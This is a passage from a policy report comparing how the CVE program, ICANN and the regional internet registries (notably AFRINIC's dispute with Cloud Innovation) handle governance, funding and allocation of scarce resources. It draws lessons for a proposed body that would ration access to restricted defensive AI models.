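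Thirteen of the Board's 24 members discussed this on 2 September. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2026), they asked for a one-week vote on replacing "should" with "must", wherever it applied, in the rules on separate numbers. They also asked for a formal procedure against CNAs that break the rules, starting with a notice and moving to corrective action or retraining, then to stronger penalties and possibly removal from the program. This procedure almost exactly matches Ostrom's principle of graduated sanctions.

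This was an instruction to write a procedure, so nobody yet knows how it will work. The last step will be difficult to use against a large CNA, because the program would lose the organisation that knows the products best and would need another way to number their flaws. Several Board members also work for CNAs. Ostrom would count that in the procedure's favour, but a smaller CNA facing a complaint might see them as competitors judging its case.

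Three weeks later CISA published a broader plan to improve the records, covering governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). By then the program had published over 67,000 new identifiers, already well above the 45,000 or so it had expected for all of 2025.

Outside experts liked the aims more than the plan. Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype wanted to see the data improve before he believed in a new era. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, said the plan ignored the biggest problem: a growing share of records do not name the affected software in a machine-readable form. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck noted that many of the proposed measures of success could already be calculated but were not public. CISA can promise transparency in a document without publishing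 the figures, and the Board had a similar complaint about the contract.

### A Global Vulnerability Catalog

Leiserson and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, propose replacing the CVE program with a Global Vulnerability Catalog. It would do little more than assign numbers to vulnerabilities and maintain their records. National or regional programs would handle tasks on which countries differ, such as warning local industries about current attacks or using the data in regulation.

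Under the proposal, a new legal entity would run the catalogue. Its board would have a fixed size and clear terms for members, and would control the budget and oversee the managers. Governments, software makers, tool developers, researchers and users would have a way to take part. The new body would inherit every existing record, keep the CNA system, and probably take over the current US contract at first. The handover would preferably be slow and complete, because a quick one might interrupt the numbering.

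They want governments and charities to provide most of the money. A company that donates to the catalogue also helps rivals who use it without paying, so most companies will give too little. It would be worse if donors did gain an advantage over rivals, since they would probably do so by distorting the records of flaws. Companies could still contribute, as long as no small group of them gave too much and no gift depended on what the catalogue did.

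Two of the formulas they mention for governments have problems. Linking fees to board seats would again tie votes to money. Charging each country according to its presence in the catalogue could penalise countries whose companies report flaws honestly.

The number of funders also matters less than the size of the largest share. If ten governments each paid a tenth, the departure of any one would cut the catalogue's income by 10 per cent. If the United States paid 55 per cent and the other nine paid 5 per cent each, an American withdrawal would cut it by more than half, and the other nine would be aware of that risk at every meeting.

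CISA had set out its objections a month before the proposal appeared. Its warning about privatisation mostly does not apply, because governments would fund the catalogue and help to run it. Its warning about instability is stronger. A new international body would need years of negotiation, and members might fall behind with their payments. CVE currently works and is funded, and Leiserson and colleagues themselves name fragmentation and a loss of contributors as the main risks of change. Not all of industry wants CVE to be independent of CISA. *Strengthening the CVE Program*, a statement from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, calls for stable and transparent funding, to be achieved by working with the agency.

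CISA's remaining argument is accountability, but the proposal is stronger on this point. The agency answers to Americans, but German hospitals and Japanese manufacturers depend on the same records and have no vote in American elections. Even the program's Board cannot read the contract, whereas the proposed charter would require public reports and independent audits.

### Numbers and models

CISA had less control as funder than its critics sometimes imply. Leiserson and colleagues say the US government wisely refrained from using its power over the catalogue, and there is no evidence that it told CNAs which flaws to number. But CISA decided whether the centre would stay open and who could see the terms of the funding. The Board helped govern for years on the understanding that it had real authority, but when that authority was tested, it turned out to depend on the goodwill of MITRE and CISA.

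An access body funded by Anthropic and OpenAI, or by the US Treasury, could hold fair votes for years and then discover in its first serious dispute that, like the CVE program, it depended on its funders to keep operating. Before any such dispute, it would need its own legal standing, a reserve large enough to survive a missed payment, and a published contract.

The one defence CVE's contributors have is that they can leave. As Noble put it, without the community the program is "just a contract". Members of an access body would not have this leverage, because the developers would hold the models.

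CVE is a poor test of whether a shared body can ration a scarce resource. CVE numbers are unlimited, so giving one to a bank takes nothing from a hospital. An organisation that fails to become a CNA can still get its flaws numbered through an existing CNA. The program grew from 23 CNAs to more than 530 without having to choose between deserving applicants for limited places. It is short of people's time, which caused the 2016 backlog and lies behind the bundling dispute. It eased the backlog by admitting more CNAs to share the work, but an access programme can't ease its shortage that way.

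Mistakes in the CVE program also do little harm, because when a careless CNA publishes a poor record, somebody corrects it. The program could therefore admit two AI companies on trial and see what happened. An access program for defensive AI has less room for trial and error.

CNA status is becoming more valuable because it also helps a security firm qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier. The CVE program designed its admission process for organisations that wanted to assign CVE numbers. It may soon have applicants who want CNA status for access to that tier, and outsiders still cannot see how the program chooses among applicants.

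## ICANN: a multi-stakeholder body that left government oversight

The CVE Board members who wanted independence from the US government saw ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, as a precedent. ICANN worked under agreements with the US Commerce Department from 1998 until the last one expired in 2016. It is a California nonprofit in which companies, technical bodies, governments and users share decisions. Unlike the CVE program, it also allocates things that only one applicant can have.

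### What ICANN controls

Every domain name on the internet ends in a top-level domain, such as .com, .org or .de. The root zone is a file that lists every top-level domain and the machines that hold its directory. A computer looking for a charity's .org website relies on this file to find the .org directory. Endings that are not in the file don't work for most people, so whoever decides what goes into it decides which endings most people can use.

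A registry runs each top-level domain and keeps its master list of names, while registrars sell the names to the public. ICANN's power comes mainly from its contracts with the registries of all generic domains, which are those that do not belong to a country. ICANN also manages the central pool of internet addresses, which regional registries distribute under their own rules. Most of its income comes from fees that registries and registrars pay.

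### Eighteen years to let go

In the internet's early years, Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept its central lists under US government contracts. By the late 1990s businesses were fighting over domain names, and the Clinton administration wanted a private body to take over. ICANN's founders incorporated it in September 1998, and in November it signed an agreement with the Commerce Department to take on the work in stages. An earlier department policy paper had set September 2000 as the deadline for the government to withdraw, but the government kept its right to approve changes to the root for 16 years after that date.

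The founders had planned for ordinary users to choose almost half the board. In October 2000 ICANN held an online election for five seats, one for each region of the world, and about 34,000 people voted. Europeans chose Andy Müller-Maguhn of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. North Americans chose Karl Auerbach, an engineer and persistent critic of ICANN. He later had to sue ICANN to see its records, and won.

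ICANN dropped its online elections for directors in 2002. Its president, Stuart Lynn, thought a global online vote was unworkable, and the 34,000 people who voted were a tiny, self-selected share of the several hundred million then online. But the change removed the only directors chosen by people outside ICANN's own structures. A nominating committee now picks eight of the 16 voting directors, and the users' committee picks one.

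In 2009 the Commerce Department gave up its general supervision of ICANN. Under a new agreement, the Affirmation of Commitments, ICANN promised to undergo regular reviews by teams drawn from its own community. The law professor Michael Froomkin titled his 2011 analysis of the deal *Almost Free* because the government still held a separate contract covering the root.

In March 2014, nine months after Edward Snowden's first disclosures about American surveillance, the department announced that it would let that contract expire too. It asked ICANN's community for a plan and ruled out any that put governments in charge. The plan took two years to write. Some Republicans in Congress accused the administration of giving away the internet, and four states sued to stop the handover. A federal judge ruled against them on 30 September 2016, and the contract ended the next day.

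### What replaced the contract

For years the Commerce Department could have given the contract to someone else, and ICANN knew it. The planners needed a substitute for that threat. They considered making ICANN's constituent bodies its legal members, with broad rights over the corporation, but chose something narrower, as BTW Media's *ICANN's Articles Without Members* explains. Since 2016 a separate association, the Empowered Community, has formally appointed the directors and held a fixed list of powers over the board. Five bodies make up the association, and each has one vote:

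- the Address Supporting Organization, for the regional address registries
- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization, for the managers of domains such as .de
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization, for registries, registrars, businesses and non-commercial groups
- the At-Large Advisory Committee, for individual users
- the Governmental Advisory Committee

The thresholds below come from ICANN's slides and BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member*. Most actions also fail if more than one body objects.

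| Power | Support needed for a public forum | Support needed to succeed | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget or plan | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | No petition in 2020, 2024 or 2026 |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Petition in 2026 found no second supporter |
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | Forum is automatic | 3 of 5 | Used several times, most recently in July 2026 |
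| Ask ICANN to reconsider a decision | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | Petition in 2025 found no second supporter |
| Remove a director whom one body chose | Majority of that body | Three-quarters of that body | None in 2020, 2024 or 2026 |
| Recall the whole board | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | None in 2020, 2024 or 2026 |

The entries for particular years are based on ICANN's logs of letters: *2020 Empowered Community Correspondence*, *2024 Empowered Community Correspondence* and, for 2026, *Empowered Community Correspondence*.

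The early steps of the 2026 petition took place in public. ICANN's bylaws require regular reviews of its accountability, a requirement that dates from the 2009 agreement. On 3 May the board approved a change that paused some of these reviews while a working group redesigned the system. ICANN gave formal notice on 11 May, and any individual then had 21 days to bring a petition to one of the five bodies. The users' committee filed its own petition on 1 June and had about a week to find a second supporter.

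ALAC's chair, Zuck (2026), argued in *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* that "remaining in breach is better than sidestepping the bylaws in this way". The address body consulted its regional communities and declined to support the rejection after receiving no input in favour, according to the Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026). The country-code body also declined. The other two bodies did not respond before the 9 June deadline, and the Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) ended the process. If one more body had supported the rejection, ICANN would have had to hold a public forum, after which the five bodies would have had 21 days to vote.

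A year earlier, the same committee had asked for support in opposing an indefinite delay to the next accountability review. Murphy (2025), in *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency*, noted that this was the first such petition since the handover. It failed in the same way. According to Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*, the country-code body objected that the cycle of constant reviews was broken and needed fundamental change.

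The board had a reasonable case for suspending the reviews, since most of ICANN's volunteers have day jobs and ICANN had not finished carrying out the recommendations of a review that ended in 2020. Still, these reviews hold the board to account, and one body that was worried about the suspension could not even get a public discussion of it. BTW Media suggests allowing a hearing at this early stage without lowering the final threshold. This would have little downside, because the hearing would not decide anything.

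The final threshold favours the board much more. Rejecting a budget requires support from four of the five bodies, and a body that does not reply counts as abstaining, so two bodies can save a budget by doing nothing. High thresholds do protect ICANN from a single angry faction. Boards may also compromise early to avoid a petition, and a log of petitions would not show this.

The power to approve changes works better, because the board cannot treat silence as approval. In July 2026 four bodies approved amendments on the oversight of the root, and the governments abstained. At the forum beforehand, participant Avri Doria said she had joined several unsuccessful appeals to the Empowered Community but was glad the mechanisms existed (ICANN, 2026).

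### Governments and outside judges

Governments have one vote in five in the Empowered Community, but their advice carries extra weight with the board. If the Governmental Advisory Committee agrees on advice with no formal objection from any member, the board can reject it only by a 60 per cent vote and must then look for a compromise. A single government can therefore remove this protection by formally objecting. The committee also loses its vote when the Empowered Community challenges a board decision based on the committee's own advice, which prevents governments from prompting a decision and then helping to defend it.

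A complainant can also ask outside arbitrators to judge whether ICANN broke its articles or bylaws. ICM Registry, which wanted to run .xxx as a domain for pornography, was the first to use this independent review, about six years after ICANN began offering it.

At the time, ICANN accepted new domains only if they had a sponsoring community. On 1 June 2005 its board found that ICM's application for .xxx met that test. In August the US government reversed its position and opposed the domain. ICANN then reopened the question, and in 2007 it refused the application. Religion Clause's *ICANN Review Panel Finds US Religious Right Pressure In Denial of .xxx* (2010) summarises the background.

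Three arbitrators, led by Stephen Schwebel, a former president of the International Court of Justice, ruled in February 2010. According to the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, they found that the board had already accepted the application and that its reversal did not follow "neutral, objective and fair documented policy". The panel also refused to defer to the board's business judgement, according to Tonkin's *Independent Review Panel decision regarding .xxx* (2010). It ordered ICANN to reimburse ICM $241,372 in costs, according to CircleID's *XXX Saga Continues* (2010).

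The ruling was advisory, but the board largely followed it. ICANN (2010) sets out the steps before final approval, which were checks on the company, a draft contract and consultation with governments. The board gave final approval in March 2011, 13 months after the ruling and nearly six years after it first accepted the application. ICM got its domain, but a remedy that slow would be of little use to an applicant for a restricted model.

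The 2016 settlement made independent review of ICANN's decisions binding. *Annex 04*, by CCWG-Accountability, the group that planned the new powers, provides for enforcement in any court that recognises international arbitration. Companies have brought more than a dozen cases since the .xxx case, mostly over new domains. In 2021 a panel found that ICANN had broken its bylaws in handling the auction of .web, and in 2022 another found fault with the way it had removed price caps from .org. Both panels left the final decision on the domain to ICANN, so an applicant that wins a binding ruling may still have to persuade ICANN to reverse its refusal.

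### Auctions for new endings

In 2012 ICANN opened the naming system to almost any domain ending. It received 1,930 applications, at $185,000 each, for about 1,400 different endings. When several applicants wanted the same ending, ICANN encouraged them to settle it among themselves. Many held private auctions in which the losers shared the winner's money, so a company could profit by applying for an ending it never got. When rivals could not agree, ICANN held its own auction and kept the proceeds, which came to more than $200 million. The .web ending alone sold for $135 million, and Verisign, the registry for .com, turned out to have financed the winner.

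ICANN did not open another round until April 2026. The fee had risen to $227,000, and the new rules forbid applicants from paying rivals to withdraw. On 17 November ICANN confirmed 1,610 applications, according to CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026). Before any applicants switched to replacement endings, the most contested ending was .agent, with 13 applicants, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. ICANN has not yet approved any of the new endings, and objections are open until March 2027.

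One new feature reduced the number of contests without great expense to anyone. Applicants could name a fallback when they applied and switch to it once they saw their competitors. Of the 287 with an eligible fallback, 152 switched, and applications in contention fell from 885 to 709. An access body could also ask each applicant for an acceptable second choice, such as having a vetted security firm scan its code.

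The auction is harder to recommend. It leaves little room for favouritism because no panel has to compare applicants' merits, but it favours wealthy applicants. Among the four invented applicants for two places, the cloud firm would almost certainly have won a place, although its risk would fall least. Auctions also give the seller a reason to keep supply scarce. ICANN's ban on private deals stopped applicants from profiting by losing, but it also made contests more likely to end in an auction that pays ICANN.

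ICANN gives qualifying poorer applicants 75 to 85 per cent off the evaluation fee and a credit worth up to 35 per cent of a winning bid, capped at $1.75 million. Fifty of the 1,610 applications came through this scheme. Africa and Latin America together produced 27 applications, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, while North America produced 864. The discounts evidently do not make up for the other costs of applying and running a registry, or for a lack of interest.

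### The sale of .org

In 2002 ICANN held a competition to run .org, the domain charities usually use. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes the internet's development, won and created a nonprofit registry to run the domain. By 2018 the registry was taking in nearly $95 million a year and giving away about half of it, mostly to the society. In November 2019 the society announced that it would sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion, according to Domain Incite's *ASO uses super powers to demand ICANN turn over .org buyout docs*.

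Earlier that year ICANN had removed the cap on .org prices. More than 3,000 comments had opposed this and only six had supported it. As a result, many charities already felt that ICANN had ignored them. Members of Congress, ICANN's own users' committee and a coalition of 824 nonprofits raised concerns about the sale.

The financing gave good reason to worry about higher prices. The deal would have turned the registry into a company with a $360 million loan, due in five years. If the registry had stopped its donations and put all of that money, roughly $50 million a year, towards the debt, repayment would have taken over seven years, even before interest and the tax it would owe as a company. The registry sent ICANN projections in which it could repay on time. It might have done so by growing or refinancing rather than raising prices, but its contract no longer stopped it from charging charities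 more.

ICANN at first denied having any power over the deal, according to a December 2019 statement that Silicon UK quoted in *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group*. But the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, and ICANN could not unreasonably withhold that consent. ICANN began asking the parties for details.

The address body then used the Empowered Community's right of inspection for the first time to ask how ICANN would reach its decision. ICANN refused, arguing that the right covered only financial records and board minutes, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*. ICANN published its questions to the registry and most of the answers, with some redactions. But the one formal demand for documents failed, much as the CVE Board's requests for its contract did.

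The decisive intervention came from outside the community, from California's attorney general, who supervises ICANN because it is a Californian charity. On 15 April 2020, in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, Becerra (2020) urged ICANN to refuse the sale, citing the loan, the buyer's lack of a track record and the secrecy around its plans. He also promised "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits. The letter arrived hours before the board was due to decide, according to CircleID's *Dot Org Sale Delayed After California's Attorney General Letter* (2020). The board postponed its decision and rejected the sale on 30 April.

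ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) gives the board's reasons for rejecting the sale of .org to Ethos Capital. The directors did not want to replace a nonprofit that had served well for nearly 20 years with an indebted company. They also doubted the buyers' promised safeguards, which ICANN would largely have had to enforce. Andrew Sullivan, the Internet Society's president, replied that ICANN had taken too long and exceeded its role (CircleID, *ICANN Board Rejects the Proposed Sale of .ORG to Ethos Capital*, 2020). Ethos saw "a dangerous precedent" in the decision (Murphy, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*, 2020).

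Sullivan's complaint about delay is fair. ICANN and the registry extended the deadline five times, and the decision took five and a half months. The complaint about ICANN's role is weaker, since the registry had signed the contract that required consent.

It is harder to say who stopped the sale. Protesters had been making most of Becerra's arguments for months, and the board had received about 30 briefings. But after Becerra's letter, approval would have risked a fight with the official who supervises ICANN as a charity. Nobody can know how the directors would have voted without the letter. The Empowered Community, which the planners designed as the check on ICANN, had only requested documents, and that request was refused.

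### Does the industry run ICANN?

Academics began criticizing ICANN almost as soon as it was founded. Froomkin's *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* (2000) argued that the Commerce Department's arrangement with ICANN raised a legal problem either way. If ICANN was making policy on the department's behalf, the government was avoiding the public notice and court review that federal law requires of its agencies. If ICANN was acting for itself, the government had handed public power to a private group, and the US Constitution restricts such transfers.

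Joe Sims and Cynthia Bauerly, lawyers at the firm that advised ICANN, replied that it was a private body whose authority came from contracts and consensus. They argued that the department had no regulatory power over names to delegate. The reply has some legal force, and the handover removed most of the legal problem by ending the government's role. The reply is less convincing for a charity that has used the same .org name for decades, because it can technically leave, but only by abandoning the address that all its supporters know.

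Jonathan Weinberg, another law professor, pressed this point in *ICANN and the Problem of Legitimacy* (2000). He argued that ICANN had adopted the procedures of a public agency, such as notice and comment, without the courts that make an agency take comments seriously. He was also unconvinced by ICANN's claims to represent internet users and to act by consensus. Binding independent review has since provided something like a court. The comments on the .org price caps suggest that the rest of his criticism still holds, although comments are not votes, and investors who own thousands of names had an obvious interest in low renewal prices.

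Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argued in *Ruling the Root* (2002) that control of the root had become a way to regulate other things. Trademark owners and established companies organised early and shaped the rules to suit themselves. Today most suspicion falls on registries and registrars, the firms that hold ICANN's contracts and supply its income. They also control one of the two houses in the council for generic names. The council needs a majority in each house to support a petition (GNSO Council minutes, 2026), so registries and registrars can stop it from backing any challenge to the board.

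Registries and registrars cannot stop the other four bodies, however, and they do not always want less scrutiny. When ICANN proposed a bylaw that would let working groups switch off its accountability mechanisms, they were among the objectors, as Domain Incite's *Community revolts over ICANN's auction proceeds power grab* reported. They may need those mechanisms against ICANN themselves. In 2020 the board also blocked a billion-dollar deal that the registry itself wanted. On this evidence, the industry has an unusually strong veto and a good deal of influence over prices, but it does not control ICANN.

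Some governments, including Russia and China, have long wanted an intergovernmental body to take over from ICANN. They had another opportunity in 2025, when the UN reviewed the results of its World Summit on the Information Society, which ended in 2005. That December the General Assembly reaffirmed the multi-stakeholder approach, and ICANN kept its role. The Assembly also made permanent the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting that discusses policy but makes no binding decisions.

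### Why names are easier to share out

Domain names are not dangerous, so ICANN can tolerate mistakes that a body controlling access to defensive AI could not. If ICANN gives a domain ending to the wrong company, it can eventually move the contract to another operator, as it did when .org left Verisign in 2003. For the same reason, it can publish who applied for which ending, invite anyone to comment and leave four months for objections. If an access body published its applications in full, it would give attackers a list of organisations and their weak points.

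ICANN's applicants could also wait longer, because a domain ending, unlike a place in an access programme, is as useful in 2030 as in 2026. Under ICANN's rules, 14 years passed between one round of new domains and the next.

An access body would also start without ICANN's bargaining position. The US government already held the root when it created ICANN, so it could set conditions and then hand over control. The government does not own the models. Even if it could hand control of them to an independent body, its temporary supervision might last much longer than planned, as it did with ICANN, where the government meant to leave within two years and took 18.

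An access body could copy ICANN's legal form much faster. Founders can incorporate a charity in weeks, and in California the attorney general would supervise it. But the attorney general answers to Californians. In 2020 the office's supervision happened to protect the World Health Organization and the Red Cross, which both use .org names, though neither had a right to its help.

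## Internet address registries: rationing a scarce resource by members' rules

Five regional nonprofit registries distribute internet addresses from ICANN's central stock. The RIPE NCC serves Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, APNIC serves Asia and the Pacific, and ARIN serves the United States, Canada and parts of the Caribbean. LACNIC serves Latin America, and AFRINIC serves Africa and the Indian Ocean. Unlike CVE numbers, the addresses they hand out have nearly run out. AFRINIC tried to take some back from one very large holder, and has now spent more than three years under a court-appointed receiver.

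### Why IPv4 addresses ran out

A network needs a numeric address to receive data. The original system, IPv4, uses 32 binary digits for each address, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses, or roughly one for every two people alive. Its successor, IPv6, uses 128 digits and will not run out, but a device with only an IPv6 address cannot directly reach a service that has only an IPv4 one. A new network therefore still needs a few IPv4 addresses to translate between the two.

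The central stock of addresses ran out in February 2011, when each registry received one last block of 16,777,216. Two networks cannot use the same public address at once, so addresses are a private good. Access to a restricted model is also a private good when computing power is short.

### Who writes the rules and who applies them

Anyone can propose an address policy on a registry's mailing list or at its public meetings, even if they hold no addresses. Participants debate the proposal until the chairs judge that there is broad agreement. The members, which are organisations that hold addresses and pay fees, elect the board. Staff with no stake in the result decide whether each application meets the policies, so applicants can help write the rules but cannot judge their own applications.

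For years, registries allocated addresses mainly by need. An applicant described its network, its expected customers and how it had used any earlier addresses. Fees covered the registry's costs, and an applicant could not get more addresses by offering more money. Staff could audit a holder later, and the contract let the registry reclaim addresses used for a purpose other than the one the holder had stated. In Ostrom's terms, the audits were monitoring by people who answer to the users.

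A test of need determines who qualifies for addresses but does not rank applicants when too many qualify. The registries responded with queues and size limits. ARIN has kept a waiting list since its free stock ran out in 2015 and fills requests as other holders give up addresses. It allows at most 1,024 addresses per request and turns away organisations that already have more than 4,096. The RIPE NCC's list offers 256 addresses, and only to members that have never received any.

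### Small blocks from the last pool

When the RIPE NCC began using its last block in September 2012, each member could claim 1,024 addresses once, however large its network.

16,777,216 ÷ 1,024 = 16,384 members

Two applicants that each needed six million addresses would have taken almost three-quarters of the same block. With the small limit and some addresses that other holders returned, the pool lasted until November 2019.

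The limit of 1,024 addresses ignored most of what the need test measured. A national phone company with ten million customers got as many as a village provider with 300. So few addresses were of little use to the phone company, which already had others, but a newcomer could start a network with them. In effect, the registry stopped giving priority to those who needed addresses most and kept some available for later arrivals.

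Giving each member the same allocation also rewarded companies for holding several memberships, and some firms opened extra ones. Joining cost about €3,400 in the first year, or a little over €3 an address, while buyers on the resale market were paying several times that. An access body that gave each organisation the same quota of model use would face the same problem, because a large company could apply through several subsidiaries.

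### AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation

Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the businessman Lu Heng, received its first block of addresses from AFRINIC in July 2013 and three more blocks over the next three years. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* puts the total at 6,291,456 addresses. AFRINIC had plenty of addresses at the time and was not yet limiting members to small blocks. At 1,024 addresses each, that total would have supplied 6,144 members, about three times the roughly 2,000 organisations that AFRINIC served in 2022.

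According to *Status of AFRINIC* by Curran, who runs ARIN, AFRINIC audited its records in 2020 and decided that the company was not using its addresses for the purpose it had given. The company mainly leased them to others. AFRINIC (2022) says it first warned the company in June 2020. On 10 March 2021, it formally told the company that it was in breach of contract.

The main dispute is whether leasing broke the contract. In November 2026 CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses Detected Outside Africa* linked the company to 81 per cent of the AFRINIC addresses found outside Africa. That figure supports AFRINIC's complaint that the addresses were not serving Africa, but it doesn't establish what the contract allowed or what share of the company's own addresses was used abroad.

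Cloud Innovation went to court two weeks after the March letter. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 59 proceedings from June 2020 to October 2023, counting applications and appeals separately. Cloud Innovation brought 32 of them, 26 between 24 March and 31 December 2021. It withdrew many and lost others. But on 23 July 2021 it won a provisional order that froze AFRINIC's money at two banks. The freeze lasted 12 weeks, until a judge declared the order void.

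AFRINIC won the main case in July 2021, and Kayihura (2022), in *Cloud Innovation Ltd vs AFRINIC (SCR 5C/30/21) Court Update*, announced that it had also won the appeal. By then Cloud Innovation had a further injunction, and AFRINIC has still not recovered the addresses. AFRINIC calls the litigation frivolous, but Lu (2022), in *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius*, reported that a judge had found the company not to be vexatious and had upheld its right to defend its position. A company facing the loss of its main asset can be expected to sue, and the number of cases does not show that all of them lacked merit.

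### A board that could not call an election

Two other companies won injunctions against AFRINIC in June 2022. After that year's annual meeting, the board had too few directors to make decisions, according to Curran (2024). It could not call another meeting to elect the directors it needed. The chief executive's contract ended in November. Several people asked the court to appoint temporary directors, but it refused.

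In March 2023 Cloud Innovation applied for a receiver for AFRINIC, an outsider whom a court puts in charge of a company. The Supreme Court of Mauritius appointed one on 12 September to preserve AFRINIC's assets and hold elections. The other registries welcomed the appointment in *Appointment of an Official Receiver for AFRINIC* (2023), a statement from the Number Resource Organization (NRO), through which the five registries cooperate. They hoped it would restore a working board.

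Before the election finally took place in June 2025, ICANN had asked the court to replace the committee that vetted candidates. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius resolved AFRINIC's governance turmoil?* (2025), the judge ruled that ICANN had no standing and criticised it for obstructing the election. Although ICANN could distribute addresses to AFRINIC, it had no right to be heard about who ran it.

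Many reports of irregularities followed, and several people complained to the police of voting fraud. ISPA (2025), a South African association of internet providers, describes the last three days. On Monday the head of the nominations committee suspended the election. On Wednesday the receiver announced that counting had continued, and that evening he annulled the result after objections from ISPA, ICANN and the Mauritian government. The court gave him until 30 September to hold a new election.

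In July Cloud Innovation asked the court to wind up AFRINIC under a liquidator of its choice, as AFRINIC confirmed in its *Communiqué*. The company argued that only liquidation would protect the networks that depended on the registry. Members voted again on 12 September, with a high turnout, giving AFRINIC its first board in three years.

### Late 2026

AFRINIC has a new board but is still in receivership. Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* reports that the receiver asked the court to release him, but Cloud Innovation objected and wanted a second receiver. In August 2026 the board needed the receiver's consent to appoint Mike Silber as chief executive. When he starts on 1 January 2027, AFRINIC will have gone more than four years without a permanent chief executive.

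Cloud Innovation and the registry also disagree about what kind of member the company is. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, explains that an entry in the company register can carry the right to vote and appoint directors. On 11 June 2025 the court ordered officials to add the company to the register. Eight days later, in an oral ruling, it called the company simply a resource member, meaning one that holds addresses. Each side now relies on the ruling that supports its position. An entry dated 9 October 2026 appeared in the register, and the receiver demanded its removal.

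The court is expected to take up the winding-up petition in February 2027. This time ICANN will be able to take part, because a judge let it join the case in May (AFRINIC, 2026). Meanwhile, some ordinary work has resumed. Operators and regulators met in Cape Town in November to discuss address policy (Tredger, 2026, *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*).

### Why ARIN survived a similar fight

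In 2018 ARIN moved to take back about 735,000 addresses after finding that Micfo, an American hosting company, had obtained them through companies with invented officers. Micfo went to federal court to stop it, but its contract with ARIN required arbitration. In May 2019 an arbitrator ruled for ARIN and ordered Micfo to pay $350,000 towards ARIN's legal costs. Micfo's founder later pleaded guilty to fraud.

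The arbitration clause mattered most, because it gave the two sides one forum and one decision within months. ARIN also has a much larger income than AFRINIC, so it could pay lawyers without neglecting its members. It is incorporated in Virginia, where by default directors stay in office until their successors are elected, so a blocked election would leave the old board in charge. That is unsatisfactory but far better than having no board.

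ARIN's case was also easier. Micfo had lied about who was applying, whereas Cloud Innovation is a real company that disputes what its contract means. The AFRINIC dispute involves more than eight times as many addresses, so Cloud Innovation had far more to gain from a long fight. ARIN might have struggled against an opponent like that, though it probably would not have lost its board.

### Rules for replacing a registry

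The rules that ICANN adopted in 2001 list ten criteria for recognising a new registry but no procedure for removing one (Domain Brief, *Erstmals soll geregelt werden, wie ein RIR seine Anerkennung verliert*). In October 2023, six weeks after the court appointed AFRINIC's receiver, the registries asked their joint advisory council to help fill the gap, according to the council (ASO AC, 2025). The council published a final draft on 1 September 2026. The registries and ICANN planned to begin the approval process by the end of the year.

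ASO AC's *Governance Document for the Recognition, Operation, and Derecognition of Regional Internet Registries* would introduce these steps.

| Step | Who can start it | What it needs to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Automatic | At least one every five years |
| Compliance review | The registry itself, a majority of the others, 15% of its members (or 1,000, if that is fewer), or ICANN | ICANN must consider the problem serious enough |
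| Emergency operator for up to 90 days, renewable | The registry itself, or ICANN with the other registries | Two-thirds of the other registries and ICANN, unless the registry asks for it |
| Derecognition | Any registry, 25% of its members (or 2,000, if that is fewer), or ICANN | A failed chance to repair the problem, two-thirds of the other registries, and ICANN's approval |

There are five registries, so two-thirds of the others means three out of four. In a registry with 2,000 members, 300 could request a review and 500 could propose removal. ICANN cannot remove a registry on its own. This protects the registries from ICANN but leaves the decision largely to the failing registry's peers, who must declare any interest in the outcome.

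The most useful rule requires each registry to regularly share its records with a possible emergency operator, so that a replacement can start work without the failed registry's help. The draft also bars anyone from amending the rules during an emergency, when each side would want to rewrite them.

These rules would have helped AFRINIC somewhat. They require an elected board to keep effective control of the registry, so ICANN could have opened a review in 2022. But they also require each registry to have its headquarters in its own region, and they preserve the power of courts to issue temporary orders. A judge in Mauritius could still forbid AFRINIC to hand over its services, whatever the other registries had agreed. In *The Openness Alibi*, Lu objects to the system more broadly, arguing that all five registries have made it harder to take part in their elections. Lu proposes replacing central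 registries with decentralised coordination. That would prevent a single court from stopping everything, but it would also leave no one able to take back addresses obtained by fraud.

### Lawsuits against an access body

A holder can profit from a long case even if it eventually loses. If Cloud Innovation leased out all its addresses at an invented price of 25 cents each a month, it would earn almost $1.6 million for each month of delay. In October 2021 the company asked the court to freeze up to $10 million of AFRINIC's money and leave the registry $100,000 a month for vital expenses. The company's monthly income in this example would be almost 16 times that allowance. The judge refused the request.

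An access body would run much less risk in refusing a newcomer than in expelling a member. A refused applicant would gain nothing from delay, because the model's half-year head start over open-weight models would run out during the lawsuit. An expelled member could use the model for that whole half-year if a judge let it keep its access until the trial. Access that ended every three months unless the body renewed it would give a judge less to preserve. AFRINIC granted its addresses with no such end date, and by the time it objected, other networks depended on them.

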